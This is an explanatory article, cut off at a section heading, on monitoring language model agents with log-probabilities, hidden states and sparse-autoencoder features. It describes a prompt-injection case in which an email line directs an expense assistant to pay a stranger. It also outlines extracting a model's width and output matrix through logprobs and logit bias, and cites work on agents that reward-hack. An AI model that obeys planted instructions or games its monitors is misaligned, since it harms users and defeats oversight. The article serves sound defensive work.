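# Tiered monitoring of language model agents with log-probabilities, hidden states and sparse features

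## What a language model agent exposes to a monitor

A language model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the conversation so far, writes text, calls a tool such as a search engine or a payment service, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task or stops without finishing it. One complete attempt at a task is a run, and each pass through the loop is a step. A monitor is a second program that watches the run and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, preferably before the step has any effect outside the computer.

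The simplest monitor reads the agent's transcript, as a person would. But a language model also produces numbers that are not in the transcript. Before each word, it assigns probabilities to the possible continuations. It computes these from long vectors called hidden states, which researchers can rewrite as a list of "sparse features" with short labels. Monitors that use log-probabilities, hidden states and sparse features form three tiers, each requiring more access and engineering than the last. The extra access is useful in practice only if it catches something that a careful reading of the transcript would miss.

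### One step of an expense assistant

Suppose a company runs an assistant that files expenses and has tools to read email, write to the ledger and send payments. An employee tells it to file this week's invoices. One of the emails is from a stranger and has a line in small type under the invoice, telling the reader to pay £4,800 to a new bank account today. The assistant reads the email and is about to write a call to the payment tool.

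Security engineers call this attack prompt injection. David C explains why it works in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A database engine can keep commands apart from data, but a language model only predicts what comes next from the text so far, so it receives the stranger's sentence and the employee's request as the same kind of input. He doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this vulnerability. He advises designers to rely more on fixed safeguards that restrict what the system can do, such as taking privileged tools away from a model while it handles mail from outsiders. That restriction would have stopped this payment without a monitor. Monitoring comes second, to address the risk that remains.

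The assistant cannot move money by itself. In OpenAI's *Function calling* guide, the application sends the model a request with a list of tools, and the model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The application then runs the code, sends the output back, and receives either an answer or another call. To prevent a payment, a monitor therefore has to act before the application runs the code, whether before or after the model finishes writing the call.

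### Tokens, probabilities, layers

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting tool calls*, a help page for its model-serving software, shows the tokens of a weather lookup in the order the model emits them: a marker that opens the call, a line break, a bracket, the word "name", and so on. The payment call would arrive the same way, with the amount and the account number split into tokens.

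A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). The token enters as a vector, a row of numbers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, so the vector carries more context after each layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

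When the expense assistant starts its reply, the model might give a probability of 0.55 to the marker that opens a tool call and 0.30 to the word "I" (as in "I have filed the invoices"), and spread the rest over other tokens. Monitors usually work with the logarithm of the probability, called the logprob, which is about −0.60 for the tool call and −1.20 for "I". A token the model was certain of would have a logprob of 0. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all the candidates, and it is low when one token has nearly all of it. Services that return logprobs seldom return the full distribution. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a recipe the company has since archived, describes an option that returns the logprob of each output token and of at most five alternatives at each position.

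The hidden state is the vector at one layer for one token. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), which studies whether a model's physics answers depend on superficial shortcuts, works mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each vector. Across all layers, each token has about 100,000 numbers, compared with the handful of logprobs a service might return. None of these numbers has an obvious meaning alone. To draw a conclusion from them, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns a weight for each number from labelled examples. For the expense assistant, the examples would be recorded steps in which an agent obeyed a planted instruction and steps in which it did not.

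A probe outputs one opaque score. Sparse autoencoders are networks meant to produce something more readable. They rewrite a hidden state as a very long list of features, nearly all of them zero at any moment. *GateWatch* (2026) builds small yes-or-no rules on such features, counting a feature as firing when its value exceeds a threshold. The running monitor needs only the row of weights, bias and threshold for each feature in a rule, so it can discard the rest of the autoencoder.

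Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built monitors of this sort at Barclays for agents that call tools. In the open model Gemma 3 27B, the features that best predicted a risky call included ones with labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". An auditor can use labels like that, but with some caution, because a language model wrote them by summarising the texts on which each feature was most active. In GPT-OSS 20B, the other model they studied, the top risk features included one about passwords and another labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges". It is hard to say what motivation has to do with a dangerous tool call, so an auditor can see which features drove a warning without knowing why they did.

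### What is available when

| Monitor | What it reads | Earliest moment | Access it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitor | The visible transcript, including the proposed call | The email on arrival; the full call once the model has written it, before it runs | The transcript |
| Logprobs | Probabilities of the tokens the model writes | Token by token, as the model writes the call | A service or server that returns them |
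| Hidden states | Vectors at one or more layers | The last token of the prompt, before the call's first token | The running model's internals |
| Sparse features | Active features computed from those vectors | The same, after one further small computation | Hidden states, plus an autoencoder for that model and layer |

Most work on hidden states reads them at the early point listed in the third row. In its main test on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks with planted instructions, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reads one layer at the final token of the request. Tatsat and Shater average over the last 32 tokens before the action. Such readings can add almost no computation. *AERIC* (2026), a study of harmful dialogue, calls a monitor "same-pass" if it uses only quantities the model has already computed and never runs the model a second time.

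It is less clear how much the head start helps. A text monitor can also check a call before it runs, if the application consults the monitor first. In the expense example, such a monitor can read the payee, the amount and the stranger's email before any money moves. Tatsat and Shater present internal monitoring as a view that logs cannot give, and their comparison marks the log monitor as unavailable before the action, but this is true only of logs read afterwards. The probe can fire a few dozen tokens sooner than the text monitor, but the model has not yet written an account number to check. The first token's probabilities are available almost as soon as the last hidden state of the prompt, since the model computes them from that state, and *Confidence Without Cause* accordingly includes next-token entropy among the baselines for its probe.

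Text monitors are serious competitors to monitors that use a model's internals. Sisodia (2026), in *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems*, notes that a separate model can monitor text without access to the internals of the model that wrote it. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives its AgentDojo text monitor word and character statistics, details of the tools, and three forecasts by a 14-billion-parameter language model. It then measures what hidden states add to that monitor, which is a much harder test for a probe than beating random guessing.

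Hidden states also exist only briefly, and operators rarely keep them, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026). An operator who did not save them can still run the stored transcript through an open model, called a reader model here, and read that model's internals. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with AgentDojo runs, taking hidden states from Gemma-2-2B as it reads the transcripts of a far larger agent, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. This method requires the same access as a text monitor. It captures the small model's reaction to the text, but cannot recover anything that happened inside the large model without leaving a trace in the transcript.

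### "Grey-box" means several things

Papers on evaluation and security often sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but they define these labels differently. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (2025) and *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) both classify scores from token probabilities as white-box. *Diff Mining* (2026) and *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) call much the same access grey-box. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also includes some hidden activations in grey-box access.

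Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write for investigators working after an incident, define grey-box access differently. Their grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and tool-call traces but not the model's internals, and logprobs are not part of the definition. A firm that rents its model and keeps good logs therefore has grey-box access under their definition but black-box access under that of Charnock and colleagues. Naming the required signal, as in "needs the logprobs of the output tokens", is safer because it leaves little to interpret.

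### What the monitor is supposed to catch

An alarm also needs a target problem to detect, and the targets in this literature are quite different. One is task failure, where the run ends and the invoices are not in the ledger. *The cognitive companion* (2026) addresses one cause of task failure, an agent whose reasoning degrades or starts to loop. Another target is wrong tool calls, which Tatsat and Shater divide into missed calls and unnecessary ones. A third is harmful or unauthorised actions, such as the payment to the stranger.

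Task failure and harm can easily occur without each other. An assistant hijacked by a thief may file every invoice correctly and also pay the thief, in which case a task-failure monitor should not raise an alert. An assistant that tries forty times to open a damaged attachment and then gives up has failed without harming anyone.

A signal can therefore be good for one target and poor for another. If the employee never said which cost centre to use, several candidates share the probability, and high entropy is a sensible warning of a wrong argument. But the planted instruction supplies the account number in full, so the model only has to copy it and may do so with near certainty. A successful injection would probably have low entropy, though this is an inference from how copying works, and only recorded runs can show how often it holds.

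Hidden states carry more information, but a probe extracts only what it was trained to label. Tatsat and Shater trained one probe for whether a step needs a tool and another for how risky the next call is. In their illustrative trace, a request for Tesla's income statement scored 0.881 on tool need, while the risk probe assigned 0.997 to "low". Both scores are reasonable, and neither could replace the other. The risk labels are based on the type of action: lookups are mostly low, bounded writes medium, and authentication, outbound messages and dangerous execution high. A payment requested by the employee and one prompted by instructions in the email would get the same label, so a probe could reproduce the labels perfectly without helping to distinguish the two.

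### Counting hits and false alarms

Tatsat and Shater's tool-need probe on GPT-OSS 20B provides convenient counts. The probe is meant to detect steps that require a tool, so an alarm does not indicate misbehavior.

| | Probe raises the flag | Probe stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Step needs a tool (1,027) | 760 | 267 |
| Step needs no tool (966) | 225 | 741 |

The monitor caught 760 of the 1,027 target steps, a recall of 74.0%. It also raised an alarm on 225 of the 966 other steps, a false-alarm rate of 23.3%. About half the steps in this test were targets, and a share that high makes any monitor's alarms more likely to be correct. If only 10 steps in 10,000 were targets, the same rates would produce about 7 correct alarms and more than 2,300 false ones.

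Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, hides this sort of problem. The risk probe on the same model has an accuracy of 90.3%, but always answering "low" would have scored 88.8%, because 876 of the 987 test cases were low-risk. The probe's recall on the 69 high-risk calls was 71%.

Recall and false-alarm rate both depend on the score at which the monitor sounds the alarm. Many papers instead report AUROC, the probability that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Suppose a monitor scores three hijacked steps at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The hijacked step scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Halving every score keeps the order and therefore the AUROC the same, but an alarm set at 0.5 would then catch none of the hijacked steps instead of two. *The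 cognitive companion* reports an AUROC of 0.840 for its strongest probe, on a small dataset with stand-in labels for degraded reasoning. An operator can't tell from that figure how many false alarms to expect.

All these rates also depend on whether a study counts alarms per step, per run or per task. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps will flag far more than 1% of harmless runs, because a run of fifty steps has fifty chances for a false alarm.

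## What access each tier requires and who has it

Logprobs seem to be the easiest tier to access, since the deployer needs no special hardware, only a service that returns them, but several large providers have stopped returning them for their newest models.

### Which services still return logprobs

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, as of 25 November 2026, requires developers to remove the logprob settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, or in GPT-6.1 Sol, so their users get no logprobs. It can be turned off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and the guide implies that these three then still return logprobs. But an agent that has to plan a long task loses a lot without reasoning.

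Requests for logprobs can fail even when they are permitted. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user got the logprob of each chosen token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. When the user requested two or more alternatives per token, only GPT-5.1 returned them, and the other models returned a server error. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned twenty alternatives, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed. Some scores need only the chosen token's logprob, but a monitor can't estimate entropy without the alternatives.

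Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* (version of 24 November 2026) describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. It lists both logprob settings as ignored and the matching field in the reply as always empty. This does not establish whether Anthropic's own interface provides logprobs. The evidence on that is an article republished by O'Reilly, whose author writes that Anthropic has never provided them. The article is not fully reliable, because its author also writes that OpenAI provides no logprobs for its GPT-5 models, which the forum tests contradict.

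xAI has withdrawn the feature model by model. xAI's *Chat Completions*, dated 24 October 2026, still describes an option for up to eight alternatives per token, but Grok 4.20 and newer models do not support it. The service ignores the setting without an error, as Anthropic's compatibility layer does. A monitor that treats a missing number as a sign of calm would keep running after a model upgrade and never raise another alarm. The deployer should therefore treat missing logprobs as a fault.

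Whether Google still provides logprobs is harder to establish. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Later, in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, users of the Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro previews reported that requests which had worked until that day now failed, with a message that the model did not support logprobs. When the developer J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* whether this was a bug, a reply on Google's forum said the behaviour was intended and that 3.X models no longer return logprobs. Google Cloud's *GenerationConfig* reference page, dated 28 March 2026, still lists the logprob settings and names no excluded models. The evidence for a deliberate withdrawal is therefore limited to users' error messages and one forum reply.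 J_Kvt still received logprobs from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reports that logprob requests to the same model failed a day after they had worked.

Access is better for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can host them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, surveyed the endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of the 813 endpoints listed, 710 answered a test prompt, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs on request. Fireworks AI and Azure returned five alternatives per token, xAI eight, and the other providers twenty. The 164 included the GPT-4.1 series and models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral families. They also included every xAI model then available, so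 part of the figure is already out of date. Because the survey counted endpoints, it doesn't measure how much agent traffic could come with logprobs.

Logprobs may not cover an agent's tool calls. xAI's option returns logprobs for the tokens in the reply's message content, but tool calls arrive in a separate field. OpenAI's setting is also named for a message's output text. If these descriptions are literal, a deployer might get logprobs for the sentence "I will now pay the invoice" but none for the account number in the payment call. It would be wise to test this on real tool calls before building a monitor that relies on it.

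Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, tested whether text with no authority over a decision, such as an outsider's note, still sways an agent's choice of tool or argument. They gave the model a fixed answer, such as a recipient's address, and added up the log-odds it assigned to each token, with and without particular pieces of context. This method works on open-weight models but not on closed services, because those that return logprobs do so only for text the model itself has generated.

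For closed models, the researchers therefore asked whether the context supported a proposed answer and compared the logprobs of "yes" and "no" as the first token. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini returned usable logprobs. The other closed endpoints they tried either rejected the request or answered without them. This substitute for the full method was also weak. Removing the unauthorised context should have shifted the answer more in cases where the full method had found a large share of influence from it. On GPT-4o mini, the shift was 3.69 in those cases and 2.98 in the others. On GPT-4o, it was slightly smaller in those cases, at 1.41 against 1.45. The full method had picked the cases using open-weight models, so GPT-4o may be sensitive to different ones.

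Users of a frontier model may not have access to logprobs, even though that tier requires the least engineering. A company that rents GPT-6 Astra can see only the transcript, which it can also run through a reader model. A company that hosts an open-weight model itself can get logprobs, hidden states and, with more work, sparse features. Customers who use an open-weight model through a hosting provider often get logprobs but not hidden states or sparse features.

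### Why providers might withhold them

None of these provider documents gives a reason, but researchers have shown that logprobs can reveal facts a provider may want to keep secret, including the length of the model's hidden states.

In its last step, a model multiplies its final hidden state h, a vector of d numbers, by a fixed matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, z = Wh, contains one raw score per token, which the model then converts into probabilities. A vocabulary may have 100,000 entries, but every possible z is a combination of the same d columns of W. An outsider can therefore learn d, the model's width, by collecting many complete score vectors from different prompts and counting how many are linearly independent. The count stops growing at d, or at most d + 1 with logprobs in place of raw scores, because converting scores to logprobs subtracts the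 same constant from every score in a vector. The collected vectors also determine W, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

Chauvin and colleagues cite 2024 work by Finlayson and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues that used logprobs to extract the hidden dimension and this final matrix. Even if a service returns only twenty alternatives, a caller can recover the full vector if the service also lets callers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The caller uses the bias to push any token into the visible list, subtracts it from the result and assembles the vector piece by piece. xAI lists its bias option as unsupported, and Anthropic ignores the option in its compatibility layer, though either company may have reasons other than preventing this extraction.

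Logprobs can also reveal how a provider runs a model. Storing the parameters at lower numerical precision saves money, but the rounding slightly changes the probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues list this among the changes an outside audit could detect, although their benchmark used fine-tuning, random noise and deleted weights instead. They also cite Morris and colleagues (2023), who recovered the text of a prompt from a model's output probabilities. A company might therefore worry that logprobs could expose its agent's confidential instructions.

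Other explanations are conjecture. The O'Reilly article suggests concern about distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one. A logprob list carries more information per example than the chosen token alone, so withholding it slows imitation. The article accepts the concern but argues that withholding logprobs is a policy choice, since showing them would cost almost nothing. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* guesses that OpenAI already ran a separate calculation to hide information about special tokens and gave up on the feature.

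OpenAI currently requires requests to GPT-6.1 Terra to omit the logprob settings only when they use reasoning. The model's hidden dimension is the same with or without reasoning, so a wish to hide that dimension cannot explain the difference. OpenAI may want to protect the hidden reasoning, or it may face an engineering difficulty it has not described.

### Getting hidden states

xAI and Anthropic document no reply field for hidden states. An outsider would need an agreement with the provider to read a closed model's hidden states. Charnock and colleagues describe such access for external evaluators of dangerous capabilities. The company with the expense assistant is an ordinary customer, so its realistic option is to host an open-weight model.

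The hardware this takes depends on the model. NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 pro 0813*, a catalogue entry for one of the large open-weight models, lists 1.65 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters alone would take up 1.65 terabytes and require at least 21 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Gemma 3 27B, one of the models that Tatsat and Shater monitored, needs about 54 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter and fits on one such processor. A deployer may therefore have to choose between a stronger agent and one whose internals it can afford the hardware to read.

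Open serving software provides most of the rest. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* shows how to run that model behind an OpenAI-compatible interface, so an existing agent can connect with few changes. Getting logprobs is then mostly a matter of settings. According to *Add scores output from TGI*, a forum thread about Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference server, one request option returns logprobs for the tokens the model writes, while logprobs for the tokens it reads require a launch flag and a second option. The server normally returns logprobs for only a chosen number of top candidates, not the full distribution.

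An interface in OpenAI's format has no standard field for hidden states, so the operator must extract them inside the server. While the model processes the agent's prompt, added code copies the vector at the chosen layer and token and passes it to the probe. The application then waits for the probe's score before it runs the tool call. The prompt at each agent step repeats nearly all of the previous one, and servers save time by caching results for the repeated part instead of computing its hidden states again. This doesn't affect a probe that reads only the newest token, but one that averages over the whole transcript needs the earlier vectors to have been saved.

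Alternatively, the operator can save the transcript and later replay it through the same model in a single pass, without generating new text. The vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the replay reproduces the original hidden states apart from small numerical differences. Hugging Face's Transformers library can return the vectors of every layer in such a pass. Replay keeps extraction code out of the live server and lets researchers examine other layers of old runs, but it requires an extra pass through the model. It can prevent a payment only if the application holds the payment call until the replay finishes.

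An accurate replay requires a log of the exact sequence of tokens, including the system instructions, the tool descriptions and the markers between turns. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* returns the model's reasoning in a separate field from its answer, and an application does not always have to send old reasoning back in later turns. If the log omits reasoning that was in the model's context, or includes reasoning that the application had dropped, the model processes different text in the replay than it did originally. Logging each request exactly as the application sent it, along with the full reply, avoids this problem.

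The probe also needs labelled examples, and for agents it can be hard to decide whether the target was present. Liao and colleagues labelled 10,800 combinations of a decision and a piece of context, mainly by whether the context had the authority to settle the decision. Three outside annotators with PhD-level training relabelled 2,400 of them. Their exact agreement across the four possible labels was 67%. After the researchers resolved the few cases without a majority, the annotators' verdict matched the original label 79% of the time. Agreement was 85% on the simpler question of whether the context was an unauthorised competitor. A probe trained on labels like these also learns their inconsistencies, and testing on similar labels can make a sound probe look worse than it is.

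### What sparse features add to the bill

A monitor based on sparse features needs everything above, plus an autoencoder trained for the layer it monitors. An autoencoder trained on layer 20 does not work properly on layer 30, because the model stores information differently there, even though the vectors have the same length.

Deployers can download a sparse autoencoder for some models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collections cover the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families, and Llama Scope covers Llama 3.1 8B. Tatsat and Shater's monitors also used features for GPT-OSS 20B. These models are all much smaller than one with 1.65 trillion parameters, so a deployer who wants a ready-made autoencoder may have to choose the agent's model to suit it. Public autoencoders are also more often trained on general text than on tool calls and error messages, and they may have been made for a base model, before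 its assistant training. Both are reasons to test an autoencoder on the agent's own transcripts first.

Most of the compute for training a sparse autoencoder from scratch goes to running the language model it is for. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 5,120 numbers in each hidden state, an autoencoder with 65,536 features has two matrices of 5,120 by 65,536, or about 670 million weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, or about 4 billion per token. The language model must also produce the hidden states used as training examples. A full pass takes two operations per parameter, or 64 billion per token, which is sixteen times as much. Stopping at a middle layer halves that.

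Storing the hidden states of a single layer for one billion training tokens would also take about 10 terabytes, unless the operator trains the autoencoder as the vectors arrive and then discards them. The trained autoencoder's features still need labels. As with a probe, the deployer also needs labelled agent runs to find out which features predict the target.

### Storing one run

Running the monitor takes much less space than training does. Suppose the operator wants to keep the signals from a 10,000-token run of the expense assistant for later investigation. Google Cloud estimates that a token is about four characters, so the transcript would take about 40 kilobytes. Each logprob entry takes eight bytes, four to identify the token and four for its log-probability. Each active feature also takes eight bytes, four for its index and four for its strength.

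| What the operator keeps | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 10,000 tokens × 4 bytes | 0.04 MB |
| 20 logprobs per token | 10,000 × 20 × 8 bytes | 1.6 MB |
| 64 active features per token | 10,000 × 64 × 8 bytes | 5.1 MB |
| Hidden states, one layer | 10,000 × 5,120 × 2 bytes | 102 MB |
| Hidden states, 64 layers | 64 × 102 MB | 6.6 GB |

The logprob figure is an upper bound for most services, because they return logprobs only for tokens the model generates, and much of an agent's transcript is emails and tool results it has read. One layer of hidden states from 1,000 runs a day takes up about 100 gigabytes, which a company can store but probably won't want to keep for years.

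Most operators can keep far less. If the probe reads one token per step, a run of fifty steps needs only fifty vectors, or about half a megabyte. Sparse features take up a twentieth of the space of the full layer, but an operator who keeps only the features cannot recover the exact hidden states, because the autoencoder's reconstruction is approximate. Keeping the hidden states lets the operator recompute the features or train a new probe later, while a features-only archive loses much of its value if a better autoencoder comes along. For anyone who hosts the model, the cheapest archive is the transcript and a copy of the exact model version, because replaying the transcript through that model can recover the rest.

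### After a model update

An alarm threshold is reliable only while the model produces the same numbers for the same text, and customers of a hosted model cannot be sure that it does. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the logprobs of the first token of the reply. They averaged each candidate token's logprob over 24 samples, did the same for the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. When that difference rose far above the endpoint's usual level, they recorded a suspected change.

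The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or slightly less than one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might have expected the published parameters to stay the same. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had no independent record of real changes. Only two providers answered their questions, and both declined to give details, though one, Nebius AI, acknowledged making changes regularly. A suspected change could be a new version of the model or only new server software, and either could affect a monitor with a finely set threshold.

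A deployer can use the same test to tell when to check its monitor. On 290 deliberately altered copies of five small open models, the test distinguished altered copies from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test based on algebra questions. At GPT-4.1 prices, running it every hour would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions. But it needs logprobs, so users of closed models that don't provide them have to rely on more expensive tests of the output text.

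The repair needed after an update depends on the tier. For logprobs, the operator reruns a set of known cases and adjusts the threshold. The threshold should not depend on tiny differences, because the server processes each request in a batch with others, which makes scores fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed.

A probe is more fragile, since each of its weights belongs to one position in one layer's vector. It may still work after light fine-tuning of the same model, but the operator has to check. It won't work on a new model whose vectors have a different length. For example, a probe with 3,584 weights does not fit a vector of 5,120 numbers. The operator can still replay the labelled transcripts through the new model and train a new probe on the resulting hidden states. But those transcripts record the old agent's mistakes, and the new agent may make different ones.

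When the model changes, a monitor that uses sparse features can't run again until it has a new autoencoder, new feature labels and new rules. If no one has published an autoencoder for the new model, the operator has to train one or keep the agent on the old model. Operators who host the model themselves can at least choose when to switch, because a downloaded model does not change until someone replaces it.

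## How each tier computes a score and what it can add in principle

Every monitor in the three tiers assigns a single score to a step or a run, and a higher score should mean more cause for suspicion. A logprob monitor can compute its score from a short formula, without training. Hidden states and sparse features have no such formula, so monitors that use them first need a probe fitted to labelled examples.

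### Surprisal, margin and entropy

The simplest score for a token the model writes is its surprisal, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, but some papers use base 2 and report bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a threshold set in one unit needs to be converted before it is applied to scores in the other.

Surprisal depends on which token the model picked, whereas margin and entropy describe the choice before the pick. The margin is log p₁ − log p₂, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, and it is near 0 when they are almost level. Entropy takes in every token v in the vocabulary:

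H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Suppose the expense assistant has opened a tool call and must name the tool. It gives a probability of 0.55 to "pay", which sends the money at once, and 0.40 to "draft", which saves the payment for someone to approve. The service returns only these two probabilities, so the remaining 0.05 is unseen. The margin is 0.32 nats, and the surprisal will be 0.60 nats if the model picks "pay" or 0.92 nats if it picks "draft". The entropy also depends on how the unseen 0.05 is divided among other tokens, but the margin and surprisal do not.

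*Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in text that GPT models have transcribed from images, treats all the unseen probability as a single token. In the example, this gives

H ≥ 0.55 × 0.598 + 0.40 × 0.916 + 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.845 nats.

This is a lower bound, because dividing the 0.05 among several tokens can only raise the entropy. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) gets an upper bound by spreading the unseen probability evenly over all the other tokens the model could have sampled. If there are m such tokens, the upper bound is 0.05 × log m higher than the lower bound.

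| Treatment of the unseen 0.05 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Rescale the two listed probabilities to add up to 1 | 0.681 |
| Leave it out of the sum | 0.695 |
| Treat it as one token | 0.845 |
| Spread it over 48 tokens, if the server samples only from the top 50 | 1.039 |
| Spread it over the rest of a 100,000-token vocabulary | 1.421 |

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses rescaling in a detector that identifies false or unsupported statements from lists of 20 logprobs. Any of these treatments can work if the monitor always uses the same one, but the threshold will need resetting whenever the service changes the length of its list.

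Rescaling can badly underestimate entropy when the list is short. If the two listed tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.01, rescaling turns them into 0.97 and 0.03, which gives an entropy of only 0.14 nats. But no unlisted token can be more likely than the last one listed, so the missing 0.69 must be spread over at least 69 more tokens, and the true entropy is at least 3.58 nats. The monitor's score would therefore indicate near certainty when the model's next token was highly uncertain.

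Longer lists make this rarer. Across 12 models, Shapiro and colleagues found that the most likely token held 57–65% of the probability, the top five held 88–98%, and the top twenty held 95–99.7%. But these figures summarise many tokens for each model, and the positions where much of the probability falls outside the list are the uncertain ones that the monitor is meant to find.

### Uncertain wording and uncertain actions

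The assistant might give the same probabilities, 0.55 and 0.40, to "I have" and "I've" at the start of a message to the employee. The entropy is again at least 0.845 nats, but the choice doesn't affect what the assistant does. A logprob monitor therefore has to separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about what to do.

Tool calls have this problem too, because the same call can be written in several ways. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) give extra spaces and reordered arguments as examples in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*. One remedy is to sample several calls for the same request, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy over the groups. Suppose that of ten sampled calls, five make a payment with the amount first, three make the same payment with the payee first, and two save a draft. The entropy over the three strings is 1.03 nats.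 Merging the two versions of the payment gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and lowers the entropy to 0.50 nats.

Ye and colleagues form the groups by parsing each call into a syntax tree, which records the function and its arguments but ignores the layout. They first tried a language model that judges whether one text implies another, but it worked badly on structured output. Syntax trees still keep some harmless variation, so a payment with the memo "March invoice" and one with the memo "invoice, March" would probably land in different groups. The method also requires ten extra generations for each proposed call, and in their tests it had no clear advantage over scores from a single call.

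Single-call scores combine the surprisals of the call's tokens by taking their sum, average or maximum. The sum equals the negative log-probability of that exact call. Suppose a 20-token payment call has 19 tokens with a probability of 0.99 and one token, part of the account number, with a probability of 0.40, while another call has 100 tokens, all with a probability of 0.99.

| Score | 20 tokens, one doubtful | 100 tokens, none doubtful |
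|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.01 |

The two calls have almost the same sum, because small surprisals add up over a long call. The maximum separates them clearly, but it would be the same for a call with one doubtful token as for a call with five. Ye and colleagues include call length as a baseline, to identify scores that measure little more than length. They also restrict the score to tokens that carry meaning, which removes much of the punctuation. This hardly changed the ranking of calls, but it improved calibration, so the scores matched the actual chance of an error more closely.

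Where the model chooses the tool also matters. If the tools are named "send_email" and "send_payment", the model may assign nearly all its probability to "send" and split it only at the next token. An agent that reasons before it acts may have already named the tool in its reasoning and only copy the name into the call. Any uncertainty is then in the reasoning tokens.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, therefore compute the entropy of every token in an agent's reasoning at each step and reduce the series to five numbers: the mean, the value at the final token, the mean over the last 20% of tokens, that late mean minus an early mean, and the slope of a straight line fitted to the last 20%. Suppose a ten-token passage has an entropy of 0.2 nats at each of the first eight tokens, then 0.6, then 1.0. The overall mean is only 0.32, but the late mean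 is 0.8 and the slope is 0.4 nats per token. If the early mean covers the first two tokens, the late-minus-early difference is 0.6. Computing the entropy exactly requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary, so an operator whose service returns only the few most likely tokens can only approximate it.

To turn such numbers into a single risk score, Wilhelm and Kao use logistic regression:

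p = σ(w·[z, c] + b), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here z contains the entropy summaries and similar summaries of a hidden-state score, and c describes the situation, including how far into the task the agent is, what it did last, and whether the environment offers a shortcut it could exploit. The weights w and the constant b are learned from labelled steps. The output estimates the chance that the agent's next action will be bad. The context matters because even an agent inclined to cheat can't do so at a step with nothing to exploit.

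Shapiro and colleagues keep the whole series. For each token, they give a small neural network the 20 logprobs and five derived numbers, such as the rank of the token the model wrote and the change in entropy between that token and its strongest rival. The network reads the series in both directions, so it can't produce a score until the text is complete. That still leaves time to stop the application from running a payment call.

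### Building a probe on hidden states

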